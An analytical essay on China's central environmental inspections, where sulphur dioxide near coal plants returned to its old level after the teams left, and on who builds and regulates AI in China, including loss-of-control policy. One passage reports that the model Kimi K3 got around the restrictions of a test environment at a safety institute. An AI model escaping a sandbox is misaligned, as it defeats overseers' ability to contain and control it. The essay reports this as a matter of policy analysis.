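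Each province normally gets one regular inspection every five years, so the total benefit is small. The falls in the table cover the six weeks before the visit, the five-week visit and the 24 weeks after it, and together they equal about four and a half weeks without any sulphur dioxide. That is a cut of about 1.7% over five years (260 weeks). Even if the true effect were twice as large, one visit would cut the five-year total by less than 4%.

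Sulphur dioxide near these plants nevertheless fell considerably between 2015 and 2018. Karplus and Wu credit the "ultra-low" emission standards, which required power stations to cut the concentration in their smoke by a further 65% by 2020. They conclude that the inspections added nothing to this decline. The rebound does not show that Chinese regulation failed in those years, since a permanent standard seems to have produced the lasting reduction that the inspections did not.

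### How plants cleaned up so quickly

A power station can't build much in five weeks, but it can switch on equipment it already has. About 80% of the plants had scrubbers, which remove nearly all the sulphur from exhaust gas when they are working. Scrubbers use electricity and labour, and Karplus and Wu cite an estimate that running one costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin.

Karplus and Wu did not observe the scrubbers directly, so they inferred that plants had switched them on by ruling out other explanations for the fall in sulphur dioxide. A plant can also cut sulphur by generating less electricity. To test for this, they looked at nitrogen oxides, which form when coal burns and so rise and fall with output, at the 769 plants that had no equipment for removing them. Nitrogen oxide readings were 3% to 7% lower during the inspections, and some of the estimates were too imprecise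 to rule out no change. Lower output could therefore explain only part of the fall in sulphur dioxide. Switching to cleaner coal could not explain much either, because by 2015 most plants were already burning low-sulphur coal.

After the inspectors left, nitrogen oxides were 3% to 6% above their old level for nearly six months. Karplus and Wu suggest that plants were making up postponed output, since the government paid them according to annual production schedules. But the increase seems too large for that alone. A plant that produces 5% less for five weeks loses a quarter of a week's output, and producing 4.5% more for 24 weeks would add about a full week's. Some of the rise may have come from traffic, which also emits nitrogen oxides.

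Linshan's manager would lose little from an inspection under this arrangement. If the scrubber costs 30 million yuan a year to run, running it properly for the five-week visit adds about 3 million, or half that if it was already on half the time. The station can sell the postponed electricity later. The manager would have no reason to buy better equipment for one visit.

Relapses like this also happen outside China and at companies the state doesn't own. In the United States, the federal government shutdown that began in late 2018 sent nearly 600 pollution inspectors home for more than a month. *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2025) reports that coal plants polluted more while the inspectors were away and went back to normal when inspections resumed. The shutdown interrupted regular supervision, whereas the Chinese plants were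 returning to their usual light supervision, but plants in both countries apparently adjusted to the chance of being caught.

### Whether rank shortened the clean-up

While inspectors were present, sulphur dioxide fell by about 22% near plants belonging to central and provincial state firms, 20% near those of city and county firms, and 23% near private ones. The differences are too small to be meaningful. Central firms had long ignored city environmental bureaus, but a team from Beijing could evidently make their power stations clean up for a month.

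The differences appeared after the team left. In the first 12 weeks after that, pollution near plants of central and provincial firms was 13% below its old level, compared with 18% near the other plants. Karplus and Wu think managers had revised their estimate of the risk. Only the city bureau remained, and managers whose company outranked the city knew how little the bureau could do, while managers of city-owned plants had less reason to be sure.

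This result fits Eaton and Kostka's account of central protectionism, but the statistical evidence is modest. The gap is significant only at the 10% level, and it disappears after the first 12 weeks. Abstracts of the paper describe the group as plants accountable to the central government, but it contains 166 plants of central firms and 168 of provincial ones, so either kind could have produced the result.

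Karplus and Wu put more weight on a second comparison, between plants with and without scrubbers under each type of owner. The table gives their estimates, converted to ordinary percentages, of how far pollution was below its old level in the first 12 weeks after an inspection.

| Owner | Plants with scrubbers | Plants without scrubbers |
|---|---|---|
| Central or provincial state firm | 12% | 33% |
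| City or county state firm | 15% | 20% |
| Private | 14% | 28% |

After inspectors left, plants with scrubbers lost more of the improvement than plants without them, and the gap was widest for central and provincial firms. Karplus and Wu suggest that regulators took a scrubber as proof of good behaviour and watched its owner less closely. Sulphur dioxide is invisible, so nobody outside the plant can tell by looking that the scrubber is off.

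Rank itself has little effect in this table. Among plants with scrubbers, which could relapse by switching them off, pollution was 12% to 15% below its old level whoever owned them. Results differ by owner mainly among plants without scrubbers (the second column), which make up only about a fifth of the total. Those plants had to burn less coal, find cleaner coal, install equipment or close, and most of those steps are harder to reverse. There is strong evidence that plants relapsed, but only suggestive evidence that state plants outranking the city relapsed faster.

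### Why complaints did not prolong the improvement

Because residents remain after inspectors leave, their complaints might keep pressure on a plant. Residents complained about 266 of the 973 plants. During the inspection, sulphur dioxide near those 266 plants fell by about 7% more than near other plants in the same cities. Over the next 12 weeks, the extra reduction shrank to between 1% and 2%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

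The complaint channel was temporary, and the local bureau, which had to investigate each complaint, answered to the inspection team only during its visit. Public complaints worked better in the experiment by Buntaine and colleagues, where volunteers kept posting them for eight months where anyone could read them.

Residents also complained about what they could see, hear or smell. *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, a 2023 doctoral thesis by Karplus's co-author Wu, lists targets ranging from small barbecue stalls to large aluminium smelters.

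Teams later returned to many provinces to check on progress. Wu found that in cities where pollution had gone back to its old level after the first visit, residents filed fewer complaints about air per person during the second. The rebound may have convinced them that complaining was pointless. If so, the teams lost information in the places that most needed checking again.

The complaints also allow a rough comparison of how authorities treated state and private plants. Residents complained about both at nearly the same rate, between 26% and 28%.

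| Owner | Plants with complaints | Ordered to fix the problem | Closed | Officials held accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central state firm | 47 | 49% | 0 | 11% |
| Provincial state firm | 47 | 66% | 1 | 23% |
| City or county state firm | 41 | 49% | 0 | 10% |
| Private | 128 | 59% | 4 | 16% |

Four of the five closures were private plants, but private plants drew almost half of the complaints, and five closures are too few to show whether inspectors favoured state firms. Private plants were also less likely than provincial ones to receive an order to clean up. Karplus and Wu do not report how serious each complaint was, so these figures neither prove nor rule out leniency towards central firms.

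### Studies that disagree about the air

Other researchers looked at the air across whole cities and provinces, and they disagree about which pollutants fell.

| Study | Air measured | Pollutants that fell | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karplus and Wu | Near 973 coal-fired plants | Sulphur dioxide | Back to the old level by about six months |
| Wu and Hu | Inspected provinces, over five months | PM10, PM2.5, carbon monoxide | No significant effect in the later periods, up to 60 days |
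| Feng and colleagues | 285 cities, 2013 to 2019 | Air pollution in general | Lasting falls, mainly in PM10 and sulphur dioxide |

Wu and Hu (2019), in *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*, used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a cut-off, in this case the day the inspection began. If the air is much cleaner in the ten days after that date than in the ten days before, and the weather has not changed abruptly, the inspection is the likely cause. They found that the overall air quality index improved and that particles and carbon monoxide fell, but sulphur dioxide did not improve and nitrogen dioxide rose.

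Their explanation is that officials concentrated on what their superiors measured. Since 2014 Beijing had judged provinces on the annual average of either PM10 or PM2.5, and these averages fell. This is plausible, given how officials had responded to the 2006 sulphur target and how many had falsified their PM10 data, but it does not explain the fall near the power plants.

The two studies may disagree on sulphur dioxide partly because of their methods. Testing for a sudden change on the first day of an inspection will miss a gradual one, and some plants had probably begun cleaning up in the weeks before the inspectors arrived. A provincial average also dilutes any change near a power station. Particle levels can fall faster than sulphur dioxide, since a city can halt construction or close a quarry in a day.

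*Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence for a lasting effect. It combines a regression discontinuity design with difference-in-differences and concludes that air quality improvements continued after the inspections, mainly in PM10 and sulphur dioxide.

By late 2017, however, inspectors had visited every province, so no uninspected city remained as a comparison for 2018 and 2019. Meanwhile, power stations were installing equipment to meet the ultra-low standards, which would have reduced sulphur dioxide and particles even without inspections. Karplus and Wu followed pollution week by week around each visit, which makes it easier to separate the visit's effect from a gradual national trend. Their finding of a full rebound is more convincing for sulphur dioxide near power stations, but it does not cover PM10, where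 a lasting improvement remains possible.

### Whether repeated visits work better

Plants that expected the inspections to happen only once had good reason to wait them out. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023) argue in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* that Beijing changed this incentive by repeating the inspections. They say a campaign that returns at unpredictable intervals works like a permanent rule, because polluters have to consider the next visit even when no inspectors are in town.

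Their test concerns firms with bargaining power over the local environmental bureau, which they measured by a firm's share of its city's industrial output. Suppose two cement works in the same province each sell 500 million yuan of cement a year. One is in a small city, where it accounts for 10% of industrial output, and the other is in a large city, where it accounts for 1%. The small city's mayor has much more reason to protect the local works.

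Shen and colleagues matched company data with readings from chimney monitors in six heavy industries, giving 16,870 firm-years from 2014 to 2018. Before the inspections, firms with a larger share of their city's output broke emission standards more often than firms of the same size with a smaller share, but they no longer did so afterwards. Shen and colleagues conclude that the threat of another visit weakened local protection even between visits.

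Their main example is Laoganma, a private company in Guiyang that makes a popular chilli sauce. To attract its factory, the local government had agreed to pay for the company's pollution control and signed a contract limiting environmental enforcement. Residents complained for years about greasy fumes. When a central team arrived in April 2017, it received 19 complaints about Laoganma in three days. The team interviewed the company four times that year, and the city and province then interviewed it too. Laoganma reportedly solved the problem by improving its technology and moving the factory.

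Laoganma couldn't cheaply move its factory back once the inspectors had gone, whereas a power station can switch off a scrubber in minutes. So inspections probably have more lasting effects when the remedy is a new building or a closure than when it is equipment that costs money to run every day. But this is a single case, involving a well-known brand under unusual scrutiny, and the province kept up the pressure after the central team left.

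Violations could have rebounded completely without changing the statistical result, which concerns the gap between firms that matter more and less to their city. If firms in Linshan as a whole went back to breaking the rules as often as before, but the most important ones no longer broke them more than the rest, Shen and colleagues would still find that the gap had closed. They also controlled for the type of owner in each year, so their estimates cannot show whether state firms improved more than private ones.

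Other changes in the same years could also have closed the gap. Beijing raised penalties in 2015 and replaced the pollution charge with a tax in 2018. The study's five years of data end in 2018, barely a year after the organisers confirmed there would be a second round, so they provide little evidence about campaigns that have become routine.

The same data show roughly how weak the ordinary threat of punishment was. A firm exceeded a daily limit about 109 times a year on average, counting each pollutant separately. Only 29% of firms received any penalty in a given year, and those that did received about two, worth about 354,000 yuan in total. This works out to roughly one penalty for every 190 recorded breaches. The ratio exaggerates the leniency, because one penalty can cover many days and some breaches were probably instrument errors, but a manager could still expect most breaches to go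 unpunished.

Wu's thesis studies the return visits of 2018 and finds that central scrutiny had a smaller effect the second time. Wu suggests that plants had learned from the first visit how serious the campaign was and adjusted their behaviour. If so, repeated inspections can weaken a threat as well as strengthen it, depending on what happened to those caught the first time.

Wu also found signs that the improvement lasted longer at plants outranking the city when the return teams gave them direct attention. Wu says only that this may happen, but it is the most relevant result for the inspections of central firms that began in 2019. Karplus and Wu had recommended the same approach, with Beijing itself continuously scrutinizing such firms and punishing them consistently. Mao and colleagues found that inspected central firms later invested more in environmental protection, which is consistent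 with Wu's result. But they studied only central firms, so we cannot tell from their results whether private firms would have invested more or lost more market value under similar pressure.

The second and third rounds will be harder to evaluate than the first. Every plant now knows that a team will come, and provinces may prepare years in advance. Central firms can also be inspected twice, once through their province and once through their group. If researchers compare inspected places with places still waiting, both groups will already have changed their behaviour.

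Beijing could see the first rebound as it happened, because the monitoring stations sent their readings to the ministry. Karplus and Wu offer three explanations for why leaders still chose campaigns. First, local governments could accept a short campaign more easily than permanent supervision of every plant, which would have intruded on their authority. Second, the visits helped Beijing learn about local problems and public anger. Third, they allowed Beijing to show effort and blame local officials for bad air.

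These motives can coexist, and later events give some support to the first. Beijing went on to inspect the firms and ministries that city bureaus could not control, a difficult step to take if it only wanted someone local to blame.

A cheaper alternative would be to use the data Beijing already has to direct ordinary inspectors. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* describes a trial that the economists Douglas Almond and Shuang Zhang are running with the national inspection programme and 297 firms. The economists give inspectors the firms' hourly emissions data and measure whether this changes which firms are visited and how clean the local air is. In principle, a bad reading at Linshan's station could then prompt an inspection at any time in the five years between campaigns.

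### Who paid for the quick results

The costs of a month's clean air were unevenly distributed. In the pilot inspection of Hebei, the authorities shut 200 firms. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that production stoppages across inspected provinces began to rise in the first week of a visit, and that the increase was statistically significant by the third.

Blanket closures are quick to impose and easy to verify. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a workshop's gate is locked, but checking that a scrubber runs properly takes instruments and repeated visits.

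Suppose a district of Linshan has 40 private furniture workshops, 15 of which break the rules, and the mayor closes all 40 for a month. If each workshop normally sells 200,000 yuan of furniture a month, the 25 compliant ones together lose 5 million yuan of sales, and their customers may not come back. The power station cuts its output by 5% for five weeks, which postpones about 10 million yuan of its 2 billion yuan in annual sales, but it can recover them later under its annual production schedule. The compliant workshops gain nothing by following the rules, and next time their owners may not bother to buy filters.

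This burden falls mostly on private business because private owners run most small workshops, and it would do so even if no official favoured state firms. Officials have risked punishment for blanket closures since 2019, but the temptation to order them remains.

The inspections also strained local environmental staff. Residents of Sichuan sent nearly 9,000 complaints during the inspectors' visit, or about 300 a day, and local bureaus had to investigate and answer all of them. Karplus and Wu report exhaustion and even deaths among bureau employees, but their source is a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so the deaths need better confirmation. The workload is not in doubt, and staff who spend the month answering complaints about minor sources such as barbecue smoke have less time to inspect power stations.

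Most of the officials punished were junior. Shen and colleagues count only 875 of the 18,199 officials held accountable in the first round, or about 5%, at the rank of county head or above. County and township staff often lacked the power to discipline a large plant, and some lost pay or promotion because it had polluted. The threat of punishment made them work very hard for a month, but gave them no extra power over Linshan's station after the inspectors left.

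## Who develops and who supervises AI in China

State firms generate most of China's electricity, but private companies built several of its strongest AI models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, which make some of the country's best-known language models, are private, as are the internet groups Alibaba and Tencent. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence that China's developers have kept up with foreign rivals and at times led. The report covers the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai in July.

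*China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of official registers of AI services, also concludes that private companies drive development more than the state does. The registers count services, so they show who offers AI better than they show who has the money and chips to build the most capable systems. The state takes part by owning companies, funding laboratories and, increasingly, holding shares in private developers.

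### What state firms and laboratories build

The main state-owned developers are two central state telecoms groups, China Telecom and China Mobile. China Telecom has trained a general-purpose model called Xingchen, and China Mobile has trained one called Jiutian. Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026) reported SASAC's claim that the two models (it spells the second "Jiutai") had led central state firms to build over 100 industry-specific models. SASAC has also published about 100 exemplary uses of AI across 20 sectors. One is a controller at the steelmaker Baowu that runs a furnace from mixing the ingredients to removing the slag, and saves tens of millions of yuan a year.

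The article lists uses and savings but no test scores, so it can't be used to compare the state firms' models with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. State firms may also be at a disadvantage in computing. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese engineers estimate Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. They expect the first customers for Huawei's newest system to be state-backed cloud providers, telecoms operators and laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment, while private developers with access to Nvidia chips will probably keep using them to train their main models.

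In March 2026 SASAC's head, Zhang Yuzhuo, told its firms to draw up a five-year AI plan, invest more and strengthen their safety governance, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. Under the wider plan for 2026 to 2030, central firms are to take the lead in spreading AI across industries, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026). They are already working on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Mo and Li (2026) reported that China Telecom had completed the country's first trial of trusted communication between several agents.

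The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own language models, the InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, a system that tests other developers' models on hundreds of benchmarks. Graylin and colleagues regard it as perhaps the most capable Chinese institution for evaluating advanced AI. But they also point out that it is a potential judge of its competitors while it develops models, receives government support and operates commercially.

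### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company from his hedge fund and refused outside money until 2026. In June DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 980 million from a national AI investment fund. A second round raised 105.5 billion yuan, and this time the state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and two large state-backed securities firms, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

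The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* described some of DeepSeek's investors as among China's most powerful state-backed institutions. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), from the finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网), relayed The Information's figures, which put the state's share of the money at about 27%, up from 2% in the first round.

That is still a small part of the company. The second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. If state investors provided 27% of its money and everyone paid the same price, their share of DeepSeek is about 4.7%:

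0.27 × 17.265% ≈ 4.7%

The national fund's earlier investment adds roughly 0.2 points, so the state's total is just under 5%. This is an estimate, because DeepSeek doesn't have to publish its finances regularly, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* notes. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, which would require it to disclose more.

In the first round, every investor except the national fund invested through a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes. The fund presumably kept some. The second-round investors also have no votes. Graylin and colleagues accurately call DeepSeek "partially state-owned", but Liang remains in control. DeepSeek competes with models from China Mobile and China Telecom, which now own shares in it but cannot vote on its decisions.

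State money has also reached other private developers. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), citing Fortune and the data firm PitchBook, reports that investors linked to the government took part in over 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018. Moonshot and another developer, StepFun, have had state investors. Graylin and colleagues found that some founders resist state investment because a state shareholder can put off customers abroad.

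Beijing can direct a private developer without owning any of it. JawaPos reported that from April 2026 strategically important AI companies needed approval before accepting American investment. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering limits on exports of the most advanced Chinese models, although laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing theirs. DeepSeek's high valuation also depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support, so it may have something like Kornai's soft budget constraint while remaining private.

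### Whether there is a national project to build general AI

Some American officials fear that China is running a secret or semi-secret programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most human work. An article in The Wire China, written after April 2025, found "no signs" of a major investment in such a programme.

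Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the state's ambitions are larger than they look, because Beijing has written AGI-linked targets into its modernisation plans, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and is mobilising state institutions, leading laboratories and companies together. Both accounts can be right, since a government can set targets for a whole industry without putting one organisation in charge of meeting them.

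Later statements by state bodies and developers fit that reading. SASAC's plans for central firms are mostly about using AI in factories and power grids. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise describes Chinese AI as organised around open development and rapid deployment with sustained state support. Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that AGI was one long-term goal among several.

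Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as two leaders who talk about AGI more than most. Both run private companies. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeated his commitment to AGI to investors in May. There is no public evidence of a single national project to build AGI. A secret project can't be ruled out, though it would have to compete with the rest of the industry for scarce chips.

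### Who outranks whom

Several national bodies supervise AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles most of the daily supervision, registering AI services and policing what they produce. It is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, so it has more influence than its formal rank suggests.

| Body | Main part in AI | Rank of its head |
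|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers public AI services and enforces content rules | Minister |
| Industry ministry | Regulates telecoms and promotes the AI industry | Minister |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans investment and the spread of AI through the economy | Minister |
| Science ministry | Supports research and sets guidelines for it | Minister |
| SASAC | Owns the central state firms | Minister |
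| China Mobile, China Telecom | Develop models and run computing centres | Vice-minister |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other private developers | Develop models | None |

The national regulators outrank the telecoms groups by one grade. They do not outrank SASAC, so if the CAC and SASAC disagreed about a China Telecom model, they would have to reach an agreement or take the dispute to the State Council or the Party centre. The CAC also leaves much enforcement to local offices, and the head of a provincial cyberspace office is normally a bureau director, who ranks below the chair of China Mobile. A private founder may be rich and well connected, but has no administrative rank to invoke against national or provincial regulators.

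Some supervisors have a stake in the industry's growth. The industry ministry helps write safety policy for AI agents, and in December 2026 it said at a press conference that it would focus on developing high-performance chips and basic algorithms, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Local governments give AI companies offices and some computing power. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, much as they judged the mayors who protected polluting factories.

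No supervisor has an independent laboratory with a legal right to examine a model before its release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill to examine models, but Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over an unreleased model, or that its test results affect whether a model is approved.

### What the binding rules require

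China does not have a general AI law. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from the German China research institute MERICS, records that legislation was on the State Council's work plan in 2023. It also records that a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its own recommendations that year. In 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into such a law, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. For now, developers are subject to narrower rules.

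The most important rules are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its provider must also use lawfully obtained training data and protect personal information. After launch, the provider must remove illegal content, correct the model that produced it and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and ask how the provider trained it.

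A company that uses a model only internally does not have to comply with these measures. If the group that owns Linshan's power station adapted a China Telecom model to control its boilers, it would not have to register the model under the measures because the public would not use it, even though a fault could black out a city. Other laws on cybersecurity and industrial safety may still apply. The exemption matters most for state firms, because so much of their AI is for factories and networks, and for any developer that tests a powerful model without releasing it.

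China adopted rules on synthetic content in 2022 out of concern about deepfakes. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded labels, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

These rules mainly govern what AI produces and how it uses personal data. None requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might resist being shut down. Officials assessing a new chatbot check whether it stays within the state's limits on speech, so a model could pass with dangerous abilities that nobody had looked for.

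### Policy on loss of control

Chinese officials have written for several years about losing control of AI, mostly in non-binding documents. The main series is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee TC260 drafts under the CAC's guidance. The first version, in September 2024, included the risk that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of "preventing loss of control".

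TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, goes further. It states that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its development outruns their ability to predict and control it. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents. But the framework's stated purpose is to build consensus, and it makes promoting AI innovation and development "the first priority".

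In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" among the risks. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final say over agents' decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the policy as both guidance and requirements, and mentions no penalty for ignoring it. Developers may therefore have formal duties that nobody can enforce.

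The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, believes it would be the first of its kind anywhere. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that officials are also building a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and invented answers.

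| Document | Status in late 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Illegal content, personal data |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Identifying AI-generated content |
| Policy on agents (May 2026) | Legal force unclear | Improper behaviour by agents, including loss of control |
| Standard for agent safety | In drafting, to be mandatory | Safety of agents |
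| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | AI risks in general, including loss of control |

Companies have also made voluntary promises. Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, joined the international safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. These promises aren't legally binding, though breaking them may damage a company's reputation.

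Graylin and Triolo differ somewhat on how much official thinking has changed. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still means security and control of information, and found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Triolo saw a major change since 2025, and took Xi's speech at the conference, which said AI should "always remain under human control", as a sign that Chinese safety researchers now have to be taken seriously. The binding rules support Graylin's view, while the new framework and the planned standard support Triolo's.

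Researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance towards models that escape such environments and attack real systems. But as The Standard points out, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea the American developer Anthropic has promoted. China relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards and outside testing.

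### Whom the regulators have punished

The CAC's largest reported action in 2026 was a campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua reported that by early September the authorities had removed over 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. The published examples were accounts that faked the faces and voices of public figures, and sites whose AI characters were sexually explicit or otherwise harmful to minors.

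Xinhua's report on the campaign names the big developers, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, only as companies that had improved their compliance. All four are private. The totals are not broken down by owner, and most of the accounts presumably belonged to people using AI tools, so the campaign provides little evidence of how regulators treat developers.

An earlier case did involve a developer, ByteDance. In April the CAC found that three of its products, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the image and video site Jimeng AI, had failed to label AI-generated content properly. Diario Libre's *China sanciona a plataformas digitales por no etiquetar contenido generado con IA* (2026) reports that the CAC told local authorities to summon the platforms, order them to correct the problem, issue warnings and impose "severe sanctions" on those responsible. It gave no details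 of the sanctions, so it is unclear whether any executive lost money or a job.

| Owner of the developer | Reported actions in 2026 | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Three ByteDance services | Missing labels on AI-generated content |
| State-owned | None found | None |
| Not identified | Over 2,400 websites and apps, not all of them run by AI developers | Mostly harmful or false content |

The lack of reported cases against state-owned developers is weak evidence of favouritism. The CAC publishes selected examples, and local offices may have penalised a state firm without attracting national attention. An even-handed regulator would also find most labelling and content breaches at private companies, because they run the most popular chatbots and video apps. State firms' models mainly serve industry, where those rules restrict less. None of the reported actions concerned a dangerous capability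 or an AI system escaping its developer's control.

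## What pollution enforcement implies for state-led AI

At least two writers on Chinese AI governance have compared it with pollution control. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, writes that provinces constantly flouted environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, and he sees signs of the same pattern in AI. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how a proposed international AI treaty might fare in China, describes a scenario in which an AI laboratory becomes a "regional champion" and local officials help it adjust its safety assessments, filter what regulators hear and delay inspections, much as officials in Hebei and Shandong hid emissions until central inspection teams arrived.

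The essay gives the inspection teams too much credit. Automatic monitoring stations ended much of the under-reporting of PM10 before the inspections began, and sulphur dioxide near power stations returned to its old level about six months after the teams left. Both writers compare AI only with local protectionism, and neither discusses SASAC, administrative rank or the inspections of central firms. The expectation of similar trouble at state AI developers is therefore an inference from the pollution record, and nobody appears to have tested it on an AI laboratory.

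The inference runs as follows:

1. City regulators could not control central state firms, which outranked them and whose owner rewarded size and profit.
2. State-led AI developers have much the same relationship with their regulators and owners.
3. Inspections from Beijing overrode the protection because Beijing could measure the pollution and punish officials, and the effect faded when its attention moved on.
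4. Beijing cannot measure unsafe AI in the same way, or will not punish the people responsible for it.
5. State-led developers will therefore break safety rules that slow them down.

The claims about pollution hold up if read narrowly, because local officials also protected private plants. The claims about AI are much less certain.

### Rank and reward

City environmental bureaus struggled to regulate power stations whose owners ranked several grades above them. Rank protects state AI developers less, because the national regulators outrank the telecoms groups, although the Cyberspace Administration's provincial offices do not.

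Private developers have no administrative rank, and regulators have stopped them quickly. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that by February 2023 regulators had forbidden Tencent and Ant Group to build ChatGPT into their platforms. That summer Apple had to remove over a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. In 2018 Toutiao, ByteDance's news service, was temporarily removed from app stores because of its content. In all these cases regulators were defending control of information, where the leaders' wishes were clear. There is no known case of a regulator stopping a state-owned AI developer in the same way.

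Private developers may still have local patrons. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments steer AI firms towards Beijing's goals mainly through financial support rather than coercion. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, argues that technology companies in both China and the United States exploit local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions. *Local Detours* cites local backing for the speech-technology company iFlytek in Anhui and for the cloud computing centres in Guizhou.

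A mayor may have even more reason to protect an AI laboratory than a cement works. Suppose a laboratory brings Linshan 200 million yuan a year in tax and investment, and misuse of its model does 1 billion yuan of damage, spread evenly over China's 1.4 billion people. If Linshan has 7 million residents, they bear 0.5% of the damage, or 5 million yuan. The county with the cement works bore a third of the damage, so its head had some reason to care about the dust.

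SASAC long rewarded the managers of central firms for size and profit. It now wants them to invest more in AI and govern it more safely, but it is unclear whether safety counts toward their evaluation scores. The most detailed research on SASAC's scoring is about climate and pollution, so it would not be expected to cover AI.

Other signals from Beijing favour speed. Colville reports that the State Council wants AI to reach 70% penetration of China's society and economy within two years. Zhang points out that the Chinese government makes AI policy while also investing in AI companies, supplying them and buying from them, so it is not strongly committed to strict regulation. She thinks American limits on chip exports weaken that commitment further.

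SASAC has one tool that could work for AI, the veto it already applies to major environmental breaches. Higher profit can make up for lost points but not for a veto. But before SASAC applies a veto, somebody has to discover the breach and persuade SASAC that it was major.

### What an outsider could measure

Pollution became harder to hide once instruments that plants didn't control could detect it. Sulphur dioxide has an agreed unit, a legal limit and a trace visible from satellites, but dangerous behaviour by an AI system has none of these.

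Chinese regulators do test AI models, mostly for what they say. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes national standards, due to take effect in November 2025, that include tests of whether a model treats human-rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments contributed to the standards, so those companies may have understood "safety" very differently from a foreign reader of the commitments.

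The nearest thing to a tonne of sulphur dioxide may be the amount of computation used to train a model:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 30% of its capacity. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the training run uses about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule that required a licence for runs above 10²⁵ operations would cover it.

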